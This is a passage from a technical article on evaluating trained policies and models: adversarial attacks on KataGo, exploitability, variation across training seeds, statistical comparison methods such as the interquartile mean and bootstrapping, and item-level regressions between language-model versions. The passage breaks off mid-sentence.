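1. The adversary began with a random network. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters.
2. It played against the frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
3. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that its opponent would play as it did.
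4. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one when its win rate passed a threshold. Later opponents also searched more, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

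When researchers repeated the training against the defended version of KataGo, the new adversary used a different attack. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones, surrounded the ring, and captured it. With 4,096 visits per move, the defended KataGo lost 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%). Its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

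More search helped KataGo but did not solve the problem. The adversary won 82% of 50 games against the undefended version at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, each with a standard error of about 6 points. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions, each the last point at which it could still have won a game it went on to lose. It chose a losing move in all five.

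The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it playing both black and white. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

This cycle is evidence against the idea that results become mostly transitive once one player is very strong. But the adversary and the amateurs in it are far weaker than KataGo in ordinary play, so results between equally strong conventional players may still be mostly transitive. A tester can't rely on having such evenly matched games, because a deployed policy may meet opponents of any strength.

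An overall win rate would not reveal the adversary. Suppose KataGo plays one game against each of 1,000 opponents, with a 99% chance of beating 999 of them and a 4.3% chance of beating the adversary. Its expected win rate is 98.9%, compared with 99.0% if an ordinary opponent took the adversary's place. The standard error is 0.3 percentage points, three times the difference.

The ban on early passing also caused a masked decline. The version with the ban was immune to the passing trick and about as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it at 2,048 visits per move. But Go has standoffs in which whoever plays first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass. The version with the ban often couldn't pass, so it played and lost the stones. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs and consistently beat the version with the ban, although this adversary lost to the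 original.

### New attacks on defended versions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against that version when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

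In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One defence alternated between training an adversary and teaching KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table gives win rates for adversaries trained against each program. The 27% figure comes from the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board* (2024).

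| Defended program | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these adversaries used variants of the ring attack. A different adversary played the May 2024 version, so the higher figure for that version doesn't show that KataGo had become easier to beat.

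After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat the earlier adversaries when it searched, but not the last one. The defence did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training stopped helping. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

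The vision transformer also lost, so the usual type of network, which processes a board through small local patches, can't be the sole cause. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) found that a hybrid of the two designs was better at predicting whether ring-shaped groups would survive. Tseng and colleagues cite work in which such a hybrid was more robust but still vulnerable.

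These win rates describe programs from 2023 and 2024. In July 2026, KataGo lost an official match to a professional for the first time, but this was an ordinary contest of strength, played with a handicap. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, started each game with two extra stones and won 2–1, taking the deciding game with calm, territorial play. Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with that handicap. According to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea’s top Go player Shin Jin-seo becomes first pro to beat KataGo*, the program had been unbeaten in many unofficial games against professionals, even when they had two extra stones.

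A month later, the Chinese player Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat top Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine extra stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method as playing chaotic moves and letting the program follow. Ke's claim is not a measured win rate, but it resembles a game in Wang and colleagues' study, in which a human used the ring attack to beat a KataGo bot that had nine extra stones. Neither the match nor the claim shows how often a newly trained adversary would beat a 2026 version of KataGo.

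### Exploitability

Splitting by opponent could continue until every possible opponent had its own row, including those that nobody has yet trained or met. The worst result in that table gives the policy's exploitability: how much it loses, relative to optimal play, to the opponent best suited to beat it. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

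exploitability = (max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′))/2

J is player 1's average score, π₁ and π₂ are the policy's play as player 1 and player 2, and π₁′ and π₂′ range over everything an opponent could do in each role. The formula gives the best opponent's average score when it plays half its games in each role.

In rock-paper-scissors, scored as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a policy that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can always play paper. A policy that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because always playing paper against it wins 50% of the time and loses 25%. A policy that plays all three equally often has an exploitability of zero.

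A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent may exist. On the same scale, a 95.7% win rate is an average score of 0.91. If the adversary played equally often with black and white, the defended KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least about 0.91, allowing for sampling error. A low score for an adversary is much less informative, because it doesn't show that the policy is safe. After an adversary won 0 of 50 games against the May 2023 version, more training produced one that won almost half its games, even when KataGo searched over a hundred times as much.

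Exploitability can be calculated exactly in small games, but not in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible states. Once a policy is fixed, its moves have known probabilities, so a computer can work backwards from the end of the game to find the opponent's best choice in every situation. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that do this in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for five games: a version of liar's dice, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart.

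Rudolph and colleagues used these programs to compare seven training methods. Many researchers had believed that simple self-play was unsuitable for games with hidden information, because each policy learns to beat the last one and training cycles through the same strategies. These researchers had therefore developed methods based on game theory, such as PSRO, which repeatedly trains new policies against mixtures of earlier ones. Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings of each method in each game with three seeds, then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds, for a total of 7,000 training runs.

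Of the seven methods, three general-purpose policy-gradient methods (PPO, PPG and MMD) had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally well. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust a policy towards actions that score well. PSRO did poorly in most games, and R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash, matched or came close to the top three only in some. The methods ranked similarly when the trained policies played each other directly.

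Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest that PSRO or DeepNash's approach might remove weaknesses that self-play leaves in Go programs. These results weaken that suggestion, because neither was less exploitable than the simpler methods in the five small games. But Go is far larger and has no hidden information, so the comparison doesn't show that they would fail there. Rudolph and colleagues also caution that four of their five games are fairly similar, that they tested only one version of each game-theory method, and that all the methods might have improved with longer training.

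### Opponents that may never appear

A developer might object that a policy may never face its worst possible opponent, and KataGo's early history supports this. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did. Their stronger adversary needed about a million training games to find the ring attack.

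Making a policy less exploitable can also make it win less often against real opponents. Suppose 60% of a rock-paper-scissors player's opponents always play scissors, 20% always play rock and 20% always play paper. Always playing rock scores 0.4 per game on average, while the unexploitable strategy scores zero. The more exploitable policy is better as long as the opponents don't adapt.

But opponents can adapt, and they may easily copy an attack that was hard to discover. One of Wang and colleagues, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the adversary's game records. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without help from a computer. Other people have used such attacks against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. If 10% of opponents used an attack that cut KataGo's win rate from 99% to 4.3%, its overall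 win rate would fall to about 89.5%.

The objection is therefore strongest when opponents can't practise against the policy, have little to gain from beating it, and rarely share what they learn. It is weak for a public game bot that anyone can download. Rudolph and colleagues say that in complex games, policies with low exploitability tend to win reliably in practice, so worst-case and average results often improve together. KataGo is an exception, with a very high average win rate but a poor worst case.

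A tester who can't compute exploitability can still report how much computing power it took to train a successful adversary, which Tseng and colleagues use as one of their measures of robustness. This measure also allows a fair comparison after an update if the tester trains a new adversary against each version with the same limit on computing power. Reusing the old adversary would favour the new version, because its developers may have trained it to beat that adversary.

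## Splitting results by random seed

Splits by environment, difficulty and opponent need only one policy, but policies that came from the same training method can differ a great deal.

### Training seeds and trial seeds

Each training seed produces a different policy because it sets things like the network's starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The same policy can then be tested in many trials, each with its own trial seed, which sets things like the players' cards or the position of a cup. *Let's Play Again* (2019) calls the policy produced by one training seed a "seeded model" and shows that each one has its own spread of scores on Atari games.

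Training twice with the same seed may not produce the same policy. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, repeated one language-model training run with the same seed on a different type of processor. The average success rate over the course of training was 85.2% in the original run and 90.2% in the repeat.

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured how scores varied between training seeds and between repeated tests of the same policy, using a real robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. For a given number of demonstrations, every training seed used the same ones, and every policy faced the same ten ball placements. When Cowling tested the same policy twice, its score changed by 2 successes out of 10 on average. Chance alone would produce an average change of about 1.8 for a policy that succeeds half the time. Policies from two training seeds that score 4 and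 6 out of 10 may therefore be equally good.

An average win rate over training seeds describes the training method, and a developer can use it to estimate how well another run will do. But each user gets a single trained policy, whose win rate may be far from that average. A company that trains a large model once and releases it therefore needs trials of that particular model.

A developer can also train several policies and release the best, but must then test that policy again. If ten policies all have a true win rate of 60% and each plays 100 games, the highest score will typically be about 67% through luck.

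### Two sources of error

Suppose a tester trains S policies and runs E trials with each. Let p be the average win rate, and let σ be the standard deviation of the policies' true win rates. The variance of the measured average is then approximately

variance = σ²/S + p(1 − p)/(S × E)

The first term comes from differences between training runs, and the second comes from chance in the trials. The standard error is the square root of their sum.

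In an invented example, σ is 5 percentage points, the average win rate is 60%, and the tester trains five policies and runs 1,000 trials with each. The standard error is √(0.05²/5 + 0.24/5,000) = 2.3 points. Unlimited trials would lower it only to 2.2 points, because more trials shrink only the second term. Spreading the same 5,000 trials over 25 policies would lower it to 1.2 points, but the tester would have to train 20 more policies.

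The policies' true win rates are unknown, so estimating σ requires removing the trial noise from the observed spread. Suppose five policies play 100 games each and win 52, 57, 60, 63 and 68. The standard deviation of these scores is 6.0 points. Trial noise alone would produce 4.9 points, which leaves √(6.0² − 4.9²), or about 3.5 points, for differences between the policies. The standard error of the average is the observed 6.0 points divided by √5, or 2.7 points. It needs no correction because the observed spread already includes both kinds of variation.

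### What a mean over runs hides

In a hypothetical example, two training methods produce ten policies each. With method A, eight policies win 75% of their games and two collapse, winning 5%. With method B, all ten win 60%. Method A has the higher average, 61% to 60%, although a fifth of its runs failed and none of its policies has a win rate near 61%.

Results with two separate peaks like this do occur. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained policies on 59 simulated control tasks, running each of two common methods, PPO and SAC, 100 times per task. About two thirds of the distributions differed significantly from a bell curve. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO runs failed.

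The usual error bar, one standard deviation either side of the mean, did not include those failures. For example, if 30% of runs score zero and the rest score 100, the mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 46. The bar then runs from 24 to 116, which excludes every failed run and extends above the best score.

A small number of runs may contain no collapse. If one run in five collapses, there is a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance that none of five runs will collapse, and a tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. Rarer failures require far more runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports results from 50 training seeds and calculates that even if all 50 runs succeed, the probability that a new run will succeed could be as low as 92.9%.

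Averaging over runs can hide weaknesses even when the results are split by environment. Suppose five policies play on five maps, and each wins 90% of its games on four maps and 10% on the fifth, but the weak map is different for every policy. The win rate averaged over the policies is then 74% on every map, so the averages don't show that each policy has a weak map. Only a table with a row for each policy and a column for each map would show the weak maps.

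### Two groups of five

A handful of training runs can mislead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used a method called TRPO to train a simulated two-legged robot to run. They made ten training runs that differed only in their random seeds, split them into two groups of five, and averaged each group. The two averages looked like the results of different methods, and a statistical test found the difference significant (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016).

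*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had reported a similar result for TRPO and another method, DDPG. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and in some of those splits the two groups will look different by chance. These experiments therefore show that results from five runs can be misleading, but they don't show how often this happens.

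Henderson and colleagues also criticised papers that report only their best runs. This practice would raise method A's average from 61% to 75% and hide the collapses. The earlier paper notes that some published code includes a search for the best seed.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, used the same running robot to show how a standard test can give a false positive. They compared two methods with five seeds each and got a p-value of 0.031, below the usual cutoff of 0.05, although the methods performed equally well. A cutoff of 0.05 allows about one false positive in 20 comparisons of equal methods.

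Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran two methods, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on a running-robot task. SAC's mean score was higher by 0.93 standard deviations, a large difference. They report that 10 to 15 runs per method would detect it 80% of the time. That looks too low, because in their own simulations a slightly larger difference, of one standard deviation, took close to 20 runs. Either figure is well above the five or fewer runs that were common at the time.

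### The interquartile mean and performance profiles

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied how much published comparisons depended on luck. They trained five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the results, treating each set as a separate study.

Studies of these games usually reported the median score across games, mostly from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median varied so much that a reliable figure would take 50 to 100 runs. The median was also biased with few runs. For one method, the expected median from five runs differed from the median from 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of that method's average lead over a rival.

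They recommend the interquartile mean instead:

1. Put every game's scores on a common scale.
2. Pool the scores from all runs on all games.
3. Discard the lowest quarter and the highest quarter.
4. Average the rest.

They argue that the two usual summaries, the mean and the median, both have a serious flaw. One game can dominate the mean, as in the earlier ten-game example. The median depends on only the middle one or two games, so it would not change if a method scored zero on nearly half of the games. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores, so it resists extreme scores and varies much less from study to study than the median.

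The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of runs, which can include every collapsed run. Method A fails in a fifth of its runs, yet it seems 15 points better than method B because its interquartile mean is 75% and method B's is 60%. That comparison is fair for a developer who can recognise a failed run and train again, but misleading for one who gets a single attempt or whose policy keeps learning after release, when a collapse would affect users.

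Agarwal and colleagues do not recommend the interquartile mean alone. They also propose a performance profile, a curve that gives the share of runs scoring above each threshold:

profile(τ) = (number of runs that score above τ)/(total number of runs)

Method A's profile is 100% for thresholds below 5%, then 80% up to a threshold of 75%, and zero beyond that. Method B's stays at 100% up to 60% and then drops to zero. The early drop in method A's curve comes from the collapses. The curves cross at 60%, so the choice depends on the win rate the user needs. Method B is certain to produce a policy that wins half its games, but only method A can produce one that wins 70%. The area under each curve equals that method's mean win rate.

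A profile that pools several tasks can still be ambiguous. A drop to 80% could mean that one run in five fails at everything or that every run fails at one task in five. Drawing a separate profile for each task removes the ambiguity, but Tanaka and Mahmood point out that their study would then need more than a hundred plots.

Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, as a share of the range of possible scores. On 21 tasks, this spread averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC. They also warn against using a confidence interval for the interquartile mean as a measure of spread, because the interval narrows as researchers add runs, however much the runs differ.

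Such extreme percentiles are unreliable when there are few runs, as Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge. With ten runs or fewer, printing every run's score is simpler.

### How many runs a gain needs

For language models, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, records a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between training runs that differed only in their seeds. The number of runs needed for each of the two methods in a comparison is roughly

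n = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

Here Δ is the true gain, and the constant gives an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With σ at 5 points, detecting a gain of 5 points requires 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points requires 44, and a gain of 2 points requires about 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs required. Verma concludes that most small gains reported in this field are based on far too few runs.

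The 5-point figure comes from one practitioner's work on one or a few graphics processors, and other projects have measured very different values. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write code, and 0.5 or less for a 32-billion-parameter one. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve a small language model, most deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 6.9. The formula gives about 4 runs per method to detect a 2-point gain when the deviation is 1 point, and 187 when it is 6.9 points.

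Both of those projects used three seeds, which is too few to measure a standard deviation well. If results follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 1 point measured from three runs is compatible with a true value from 0.5 to 6.3 points. On two of the eight tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the first three runs happened to give similar results and produced a narrow confidence interval, but the next 17 runs contradicted it. The paper's main results use ten seeds.

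The spread also depends on what the tester measures. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of a fine-tuning recipe meant to teach a model to reason in Greek. The runs' scores differed by more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tried. But all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, and each averaged between 132 and 152 words of reasoning. One run might be enough to establish which language a model reasons in, but not how accurate it is.

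The standard deviation in the formula should come from separate training runs, since only these show how much the outcome of training varies. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints (saved copies from one training run) or the sampling error of the test instead.

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, suggests at least 10 seeds as a practical minimum for computing experiments in general and calls 30 comfortable. Many projects lack the computing time for that many runs. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of processor time. A team with three runs can still report them, but it should claim only gains that are large compared with the spread between runs.

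### Why trials are not runs

Krishnamachari warns against treating repeated observations from one run as independent experiments, a mistake called pseudoreplication. A million trials of one policy measure that policy very precisely, but they are only one observation of the training method. In the earlier example with five policies and 1,000 trials each, treating the 5,000 trials as independent would give a standard error of 0.7 points, less than a third of the correct figure.

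Sakib's main experiment shows how much this can matter. It tested whether a language-model agent learns better when all its practice attempts at a task meet the same simulated faults, such as a tool that stops responding. Sakib trained three policies this way and three the ordinary way, then ran each policy four times on 200 test tasks, for 800 trials per policy. The policies trained with shared faults succeeded in 66.8% of trials, and the others in 61.8%.

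The gains for the three seeds were 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points, an average of about 5. The standard error calculated from those three gains is 2.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.6 points to a gain of 16.7. The interval is this wide because three runs give only a rough estimate of how much runs vary. Pooling all 2,400 trials per method would give a standard error of only 1.4 points, which would make the average gain look almost certain to be real.

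Sakib avoids pooling with a resampling scheme (a bootstrap), which repeats these steps 10,000 times:

1. Draw three seeds at random from the three, allowing repeats, and keep the two policies that share a seed together.
2. Draw tasks at random in the same way, and keep all the trials of each task together.
3. Calculate the difference between the methods for this selection.

The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the 10,000 differences. Resampling keeps the two policies for each seed together because they trained on the same tasks in the same order. It also keeps the trials of each task together because they tend to have the same result.

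Resampling can't make up for a lack of training runs. All three of Sakib's seeds show gains, so resampling the seeds alone can't produce a loss, although a fourth training run might. Sakib acknowledges that three seeds give limited information about how training runs vary.

Recommendations for how many runs a bootstrap needs differ, but they cover different situations. Colas and colleagues, who studied results on a single task, advise against using a bootstrap to compare two methods with fewer than 50 runs each. Agarwal and colleagues found that it gave good intervals with as few as ten runs per game, but they pooled runs from 26 games and so had 260 scores to resample. With only three runs per game, their intervals were too narrow.

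Some papers calculate intervals from trials alone, which is acceptable if they say so. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) used eight training seeds and states that its intervals cover episodes (trials), not seeds. Those intervals show how precisely the researchers measured the policies they trained, but not how a policy trained with a ninth seed would perform.

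## Comparing one model version with the next

An update can raise a model's average score and still make it fail some tasks it used to complete. To find those tasks, a developer can run both versions on the same items and compare the results item by item. An item might be an exam question, a programming problem or a robot task with a fixed starting scene. A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse.

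In an invented example, the old version solves 800 of 1,000 tasks and the new version solves 820.

| | New version solves | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version solves | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version fails | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The success rate rises by two points because there are 80 positive flips and 60 negative ones. The number of negative flips can't be inferred from the totals alone, because an improvement from 800 to 820 successes could involve anywhere from 0 to 180 of them.

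Researchers define the negative flip rate in two ways. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divide the negative flips by all items, which gives 60/1,000 = 6.0%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide them by the items the old version solved, which gives 60/800 = 7.5%. The second rate is more useful to someone who already relies on the old version, because it is the chance that the new version fails an item the old one solved. The two rates differ more when the old version solved fewer items. If it had solved only 200 items, the same 60 negative flips would be 6% of all items but 30% of the solved ones.

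Negative flips occur even when a new version is only as accurate as the old one. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different starting parameters. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, but their results differed on 10.4% of them. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one classifier with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the images. Some of the flips after any retraining therefore come from ordinary variation between training runs rather than from the developer's intended change.

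To compare updates with different error rates, Yan and colleagues divide the negative flip rate by the rate that unrelated errors would produce:

relative rate = negative flip rate/(old success rate × new failure rate)

In the example, this is 0.06/(0.80 × 0.18) = 42%. Two versions whose errors had nothing to do with each other would score 100%.

Developers can reduce negative flips without making the new version more accurate. Yan and colleagues trained a new classifier to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on the images the old one had classified correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of images, while the error rate rose only slightly, from 30.3% to 30.5%.

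### Flips without an update

A policy whose output is partly random will flip against itself. Suppose the old version solves an item with probability p and the new version solves it with probability q. If each version tries the item once, the chance of a negative flip is p(1 − q). With no change between versions, q equals p, and the chance is

p(1 − p)

For an item that the policy solves 90% of the time, this is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. It peaks at 25% for an item solved half the time and is zero for items always or never solved.

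The 60 lost tasks in the example might therefore be due to chance. Suppose the old version always solves 600 of the tasks, never solves 100, and solves each of the other 300 two thirds of the time. It solves 800 on average, but two runs would produce about 300 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 67 negative flips. A tester who counts flips should run the old version twice, under the same settings as the comparison with the new version, and report how often its results flip between runs.

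Fixing the trial seed helps only partly when comparing two versions of a game policy. Both can start from the same position with the same cards, but their games diverge once they choose different moves.

Testers of language models often remove the randomness with greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Repeated runs of the old version should then give the same answers, but a single answer is still weak evidence of how reliable the model is in normal use. An item's success rate in normal use could fall from 95% to 55% without a flip, and a tiny change in probabilities could cause one.

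### Reliable change

Running each version many times on each item gives a better measure. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed a method for this from clinical psychology, the Reliable Change Index. Therapists use it to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. For language models, it works as follows:

1. Run each version ten times on every item and record the share of correct answers.
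2. Split the ten runs into two halves at random, many times, and measure how well the halves agree across items. This gives a reliability r between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate each version's typical error, e = SD × √(1 − r), where SD is the standard deviation of the items' shares.
4. Combine the two errors into S = √(e² for the old version + e² for the new version).
5. For each item, divide the change in its share by S. A result above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable decline.

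Cacioli applied this to 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge exam for language models, divided equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. Accuracy rose from 44.9% with Qwen2.5-7B to 47.7% with Qwen3-8B, both small open-weight models. Cacioli set aside 1,348 questions at the floor or ceiling, where he could not detect a change. Accuracy reliably improved on 306 of the other 652 questions and reliably declined on 254.

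Splitting the questions by subject revealed a masked decline in both of the updates he studied. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, more law questions declined than improved, while the other three subjects gained. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, physics lost and law gained. (For the Llama update, the paper gives the share of analysable questions that changed as both 62.1% and 44.7%, so its exact counts are uncertain.)

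The method's threshold for calling a change reliable seems too low. It uses a single error, S, for all questions, and S is small because most questions hardly vary between runs. For both updates, a change of two correct answers in ten counts as reliable. But a question that a model solves half the time will show a change at least that large in about half of all comparisons between two sets of ten runs, even without an update. For a question it solves 90% of the time, the figure is 24%. Cacioli considers the single error conservative because using separate errors for different levels of difficulty flagged even more changes, but these binomial calculations suggest the opposite for questions of middling difficulty.

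Even so, chance can't explain most of the Qwen changes. Among the reliably changed questions, the median change was nine answers out of ten, and 84% changed by at least four answers.

Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many declines chance would produce. Qwen's 254 declines did not exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffles, which was 299, but this does not show that the declines are noise. If each shuffle swaps the two versions' results at random, the 560 changed questions will split about evenly into gains and losses, and 299 is roughly the upper limit to expect for either. Such a shuffle tests only whether the changes lean in one direction. Ten more runs of the old version would directly test whether the changes are real.

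Greedy decoding missed many of the changes. For the Llama update, it showed no flip on 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that the index classed as reliably changed. Of the 329 questions it flagged as changed, the index classed 83 (25%) as unchanged. The abstract gives 25% as the share of all unchanged questions that were flagged, but that share is about 5%.

### Flips in language-model updates

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), an early study of language models, found many negative flips between versions with nearly equal scores. Llama 1 and Llama 2, fine-tuned in the same way on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, scored 72.7% and 72.9%. Yet 10.3% of all items were negative flips, which Llama 1 answered correctly and Llama 2 did not. Updating Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 raised the score on the same test from 32% to 70% with only 2.5% negative flips,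 partly because Phi 1 had fewer correct answers to lose.

The method in *MUSCLE* trains a small add-on for the new model. Training moves the add-on's next-token predictions towards the old version's where they are wrong, and towards the new version's elsewhere. In the Llama update, this cut negative flips by 41%, to 6.1% of items. It also raised accuracy to 79.5%, which alone leaves fewer errors that could be negative flips. Yan and colleagues' relative rate, calculated from these figures, fell by less, from 52% to 41%. For an update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 on the same test, negative flips rose slightly.

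Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases in which both versions are wrong but give different answers. They argue that people learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes, so replacing an old mistake with a new one can still cause trouble.

Sheng and Lu studied more recent releases, testing five updates within four families of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They treated the much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a separate case. Their six benchmarks cover multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). They used greedy decoding and excluded answers that reached the length limit. The table shows the change in accuracy and the negative flips on two of the benchmarks, with rates as a share of the items the old version solved.

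| Update | MMLU-Pro, change (points) | MMLU-Pro, negative flips | MATH, change (points) | MATH, negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) | +7.5 | 180 of 3,437 (5.2%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29.1%) | +23.6 | 228 of 1,139 (20.0%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 234 of 826 (28.3%) | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 274 of 999 (27.4%) | +19.6 | 152 of 2,510 (6.1%) |
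| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) | +32.0 | 115 of 650 (17.7%) |

After one update that raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 14 points, the new version still got a quarter of the questions wrong that the old version had answered correctly. This share, which is Sheng and Lu's definition of the negative flip rate, ranged from 2.6% to 23.6% on GSM8K, from 29% to 47% on GPQA, and from 10% to 25% on the two programming tests. Dividing by all questions instead gives a much lower rate. For the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, the rate is 29.3% by Sheng and Lu's definition but 12.2% of all 3,000 questions.

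Lucky guesses account for some of these flips. GPQA questions have four options, and the models score not far above the 25% expected from guessing. If the old version guessed correctly and the new version also guesses, the new version has a 75% chance of being wrong. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, because an answer that a model repeats every time can still be a guess.

The old version's confidence in its answers does not reliably predict which items an update will lose. Among the items that the old version had solved, Sheng and Lu calculated the probability that a randomly chosen negative flip had lower confidence than a randomly chosen item that the new version still solved. A value of 0.5 would mean that confidence has no predictive value. On MMLU-Pro, the values for the five updates ranged from 0.74 to 0.84, so the lost questions tended to be those the old version had answered with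 less confidence. The values were lower on the two mathematics tests (0.54 to 0.70) and the programming tests (0.44 to 0.70). For the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, the value on MMLU-Pro was 0.30, which means that the old version had tended to be more confident about the answers that were lost than about those that were kept.

A tester who rechecks only the old version's uncertain answers will therefore miss many negative flips, especially in programming. But the evidence for programming is limited, because each update produced only 10 to 17 negative flips on HumanEval and 17 to 40 on MBPP.

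Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that don't require knowing the right answers. No sign worked best for every update, but the new version's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, it often helped to add a measure of how differently the two versions rated the same text.

A developer could use such warnings to send risky requests back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests in three of their comparisons. For Gemma on HumanEval, the best case, rerouting repaired 5 of 17 negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. For Llama on MBPP, it repaired 8 of 26 but left accuracy unchanged, because the old version failed other tasks that the new one would have solved. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signs after seeing the results, so the benefits in practice would probably be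 smaller.

### Checkpoints within a training run

A single training run also produces a series of versions, and later ones can be worse than earlier ones. In reinforcement learning, a policy collects its own training data by acting, so a bad update can lead to worse data and further bad updates. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far policies fall below their earlier best. They define degradation as

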